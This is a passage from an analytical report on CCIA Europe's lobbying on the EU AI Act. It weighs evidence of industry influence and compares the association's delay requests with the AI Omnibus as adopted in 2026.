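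The group also obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Google called the copyright disclosure rule "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". CCIA Europe made very similar arguments in its July 2023 paper. The overlap is to be expected because Google and Meta are members, but it is unclear from the papers whether the association or the companies developed the arguments first.

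The evidence that this lobbying changed the law is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) credited a "lobby blitz" with getting Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Four months later, Parliament adopted duties for foundation models. The group's *Byte by byte* then argued that lobbying appeared to have persuaded Parliament to drop its plan to class all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Its evidence was mainly the timing, and some members of Parliament had their own objections to the plan. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said it would class many harmless activities as high-risk.

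Governments and European start-ups also pushed against the rules. The US government sent suggested edits in August 2023, and France wanted to protect its young AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) drew attention to the French start-up Mistral AI, whose head of EU relations, Cédric O, was a former minister with access to President Macron. LobbyControl's Felix Duffy said the German government had given the start-up Aleph Alpha privileged access, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). These accounts offer another explanation for why the three governments resisted the rules, but they are not evidence about CCIA Europe.

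In the same December 2023 publication, Corporate Europe Observatory described it as a victory for Big Tech that companies can assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk. This is the part of the deal that CCIA Europe welcomed, but it concerns high-risk systems, not the duties on GPAI models.

The two groups based their account of the Code of Practice on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They found that model providers had their own workshops with the experts chairing the drafting, while about 350 other organisations mostly had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs would answer. The European Commission had announced one round of these provider workshops for January 2025. Providers were only 5% of the participants, as CCIA Europe complained, but they had more direct access to the chairs than most of the others.

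The most specific evidence of influence concerns discrimination. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" move from the list of risks that providers had to address to an optional list. That change appeared in the third draft, which also softened the copyright measures, for example by replacing a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. This is consistent with the groups' claim that the companies got their way, but the drafters may have had other reasons. The groups name Google, Microsoft and Meta in their account of the code, but not CCIA.

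## What delay did CCIA Europe ask for, and what did it get?

In June 2025, CCIA Europe asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act, including the GPAI rules due to apply that August, but those rules applied on time. A year later, the AI Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. CCIA Europe had supported the new fixed dates in January 2026. It got much less than it wanted on the transparency rules and nothing on several of its enforcement requests.

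### From an open-ended pause to fixed dates

The public campaign began on 26 June 2025, as heads of state and government met in Brussels. CCIA Europe urged them to "stop the clock" until the missing guidance and standards were in place, but proposed no end date. It was most concerned about the GPAI duties. It also warned that a rushed start could jeopardise the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. It didn't estimate how much of that depended on the Act's timetable.

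On 9 July, 43 civil society associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC represents consumer organisations.

After the GPAI duties took effect on 2 August, the campaign turned to the rules due in August 2026. In *Simplifying the EU digital rulebook for innovation* (2025), its October response to a Commission consultation, CCIA Europe asked for a delay until "at least 12 months after relevant guidance, codes of practice, or technical standards" became available. It repeated the request word for word in a position paper that month, *Unlocking innovation through simpler EU tech rules* (2025). The wording didn't specify whether the 12 months would start with the first of these documents or the last. Because CCIA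 Europe didn't expect the standards before mid-2026, its request implied a start in mid-2027 at the earliest.

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when standards and guidance were ready. The Annex III rules would apply six months after that decision, and the Annex I rules 12 months after. If the Commission made no decision, the Annex III rules would apply on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028.

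CCIA Europe responded the same day in *Digital Omnibus* (2025). It welcomed the timetable as more realistic but objected that an early decision could leave companies with only six to 12 months to prepare. It also regretted that the Commission hadn't raised the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. On 4 December, the day before telecommunications ministers met, it pressed governments to adopt the delay well before August 2026 (CCIA Europe, *Don't Let Digital Simplification Stall, EU Member States Warned by Tech Sector*, 2025).

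In its January 2026 position paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe*, the association asked legislators to drop the Commission's trigger and use the two latest dates as fixed start dates. In October it had wanted the start date to depend on when the guidance and standards arrived, but it now called such a mechanism "complex and arbitrary". The objection made sense, because the proposal offered half the notice the association wanted for Annex III systems and left the timing to the Commission. But fixed dates also meant giving up the guarantee of a full year's notice. Connect Europe (2025), which represents telecoms operators, had asked the month before for a delay until one year after the standards and guidelines were in place.

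The January paper also suggested splitting the new deadlines into a separate proposal if the negotiations stalled. By March, Parliament and the Council agreed on the two fixed dates, so the split was unnecessary, and CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (March 2026) focused on getting more time for the transparency rules. When negotiators reached a deal in May, the association called the high-risk delay "the bare minimum" and the other improvements minimal (CCIA Europe, *AI Omnibus*, May 2026).

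Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. That was six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

### How late were the guidance and standards?

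CCIA Europe argued for a delay mainly on the grounds that companies couldn't prepare for rules whose details were missing. The details of the GPAI duties did come late, but not by long. Article 56 of the Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, and it came out about ten weeks late, on 10 July. The Commission published its guidelines and the template for training-data summaries later that month, so providers had all three documents only days before the duties applied.

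The delay was more serious for high-risk systems. Companies that follow the Act's harmonised technical standards are legally presumed to meet the duties those standards cover. In May 2026, less than three months before the Annex III rules were due, CCIA Europe said the necessary standards were still missing.

The legislators agreed with this part of CCIA Europe's case. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) justifies the new dates in its recitals by citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also lists delays in designating conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale.

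Companies can meet the duties without harmonised standards, but they then have to work out for themselves what is sufficient. Where product law lets makers of Annex I products assess their own products, they can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or official specifications covering all the high-risk requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and the bodies that do this work were also late.

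The code of practice and the Commission's guidelines for the Article 50 transparency rules were also late. Both were unfinished in May 2026, and CCIA Europe expected them around 2 August, when the rules took effect.

The new dates don't guarantee enough time either. Unless the standards are ready by 2 December 2026, companies with Annex III systems won't get the year's notice that CCIA Europe first asked for. For Annex I, the law requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the overlap with product legislation by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply. In a statement recorded in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission objected that this deadline could make the guidelines less reliable.

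### What the AI Omnibus gave CCIA Europe

The table compares the association's main requests with the adopted text.

| CCIA Europe's request | Is it in the adopted law? |
|---|---|
| Pause the GPAI duties | No. They applied on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus doesn't change that date |
| Fixed dates for the high-risk rules | Yes. 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| A 12-month grace period for Article 50(2) and 50(4), covering new and existing systems | Mostly no. Four months, for Article 50(2) only and for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
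| Mutual recognition of decisions by national authorities | No |
| A legal mandate for regulators to promote innovation | No |
| Small-firm relief for all companies | No. Some of it now extends to small mid-caps, which have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to count for the AI Act's cybersecurity article | Yes, under conditions that the Cyber Resilience Act already contained |
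| Use of data protection assessments to meet the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights | Partly. Deployers can refer to them or reuse sections |
| Exemption of AI-generated code from the marking duty | No |

The small-firm relief includes simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines. CCIA Europe argued in January that a system's risk depends on its nature and use, so the size of its provider shouldn't matter. This fits its wider case for regulating how AI is used. But the relief also reflects the cost of paperwork, which is a bigger burden for a company with 50 employees than for Google or Amazon.

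Much of what the association obtained was already in the Commission's proposal, including the two latest dates. The main change in its favour during the negotiations was the removal of the trigger. On other points, the legislators moved away from its position. They cut the proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. They also kept a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission had wanted to replace with a duty on itself and the member states. But that duty is weaker than before, because companies are no longer expected to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

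The legislators also rejected the Commission's plan to end the registration duty for providers that judge a system in an Annex III area not to be high-risk. These providers must still enter the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus shortens the entry. CCIA Europe regretted that the duty remains.

The association complained in the same statement that AI developers and deployers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was fair for deployers and for providers launching new systems, but the association left out the extra four months for generative systems already on the market. Belgium told the Council that it regretted even this postponement because of the dangers of deepfakes.

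### Testing the "article by article" analysis

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which attributed much of the Commission's proposal to lobbying. The groups compared proposed changes with passages from companies' and trade associations' lobbying papers, many of them responses to the Commission's consultation, and treated similarities as evidence of influence. Most of the changes concern data protection law, but three concern the AI Act.

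| Proposed change to the AI Act | Lobbying texts quoted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk rules | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| End registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Rejected, though the entry is shorter |
| Let providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | Google, ITI | Adopted, but only where "strictly necessary" |

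The analysis therefore links CCIA to only one of the three. The association supported the change on bias data, but the January paper in which it called the change "fundamental" came after the Commission's proposal and can't have influenced it.

The quotation about the delay is accurate and comes from CCIA Europe's October response, which predates the Commission's proposal. The proposal only partly matched CCIA Europe's request. It offered 12 months' notice for Annex I but six for Annex III, and did not pause the GPAI duties. DigitalEurope had also asked for 12 months, so the resemblance doesn't establish which association, if either, persuaded the Commission.

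A bigger weakness is that the method looks for requests that succeeded and leaves out those that failed. At least five other requests about the AI Act in the same October response were missing from the proposal, since CCIA Europe was still pressing for them in November or January:

- mutual recognition of national authorities' decisions;
- a common definition of automated systems across EU laws;
- wider exemptions from the high-risk category;
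- use of data protection assessments in place of fundamental rights assessments;
- removal of the wording that extends EU copyright rules abroad.

The groups sometimes consider other lobbies. For example, they concluded that insurers were probably decisive in the proposed change to data protection rules on automated decisions. But similar wording is not enough to support their claim that the campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration to delay the AI Act "has clearly paid off". Minutes of meetings or internal Commission drafts would be stronger evidence.

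CCIA declined to comment on the analysis, but DigitalEurope answered it.

### Who else wanted a delay?

In its June 2025 statement calling for a pause, CCIA Europe said it was echoing appeals that several governments and members of Parliament had made in the preceding days. France and Germany then supported the wider effort to simplify digital rules, according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

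European companies wanted changes too. The European AI Forum welcomed the longer deadlines and said the package included many of its own proposals (*Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, 2025). BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said the Commission was answering long-standing demands from European business owners, not "yielding to external pressure" (*Digital Omnibus proposals*, 2025). In April 2026, a group of industry associations called for a swift agreement (BSA, *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

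The large American companies may have influenced this support, since they also belong to some European associations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl point out that all the Big Tech companies are members of DigitalEurope. DigitalEurope's request for a 12-month delay is therefore not fully independent of CCIA Europe's. However, start-ups and telecoms operators had their own reasons to want more time.

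The US administration also pushed the Commission in trade talks to remove digital rules it considered too restrictive for American companies, and it criticized the AI Act, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. This pressure could have made the Commission more willing to propose a delay, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the missing standards. They gave the Commission a reason to postpone the high-risk rules whatever Washington or CCIA Europe wanted.

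### Does the delay leave people unprotected?

Critics object that the delay lets companies sell risky systems for longer without the Act's safeguards. For example, an employer can use software to rank job applicants before the software's provider has to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also argue that the delay gives lobbyists time to seek further cuts. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a paper by the civil liberties group Liberties, said the EU should reject calls to stop the clock "out of hand".

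Data protection, equality and product safety laws still apply to such systems, as do the Act's bans, so the two campaign groups overstate the point when they say companies can release them "without any safeguards". A new ban on "nudifier" apps applies from 2 December 2026. But these rules don't replace the high-risk duties. A rejected applicant may be able to sue for discrimination, but the high-risk duties would require the provider to look for bias before selling the software.

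Some effects of the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, and later copies of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. CCIA Europe had asked legislators to make clear that systems launched before the new dates would benefit from the delay. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

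Industry groups reply that the original date would not have produced real protection. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that compliance was unrealistic while standards and guidance were missing and several countries were still setting up their enforcement authorities. This is a good argument for giving companies more time, especially those that need standards to assess their own products. It is a less convincing argument for postponing every high-risk duty, because a provider can document its system or arrange human oversight before the standards are complete. The EU could have started those duties on time and delayed the fines, as it did for GPAI models.
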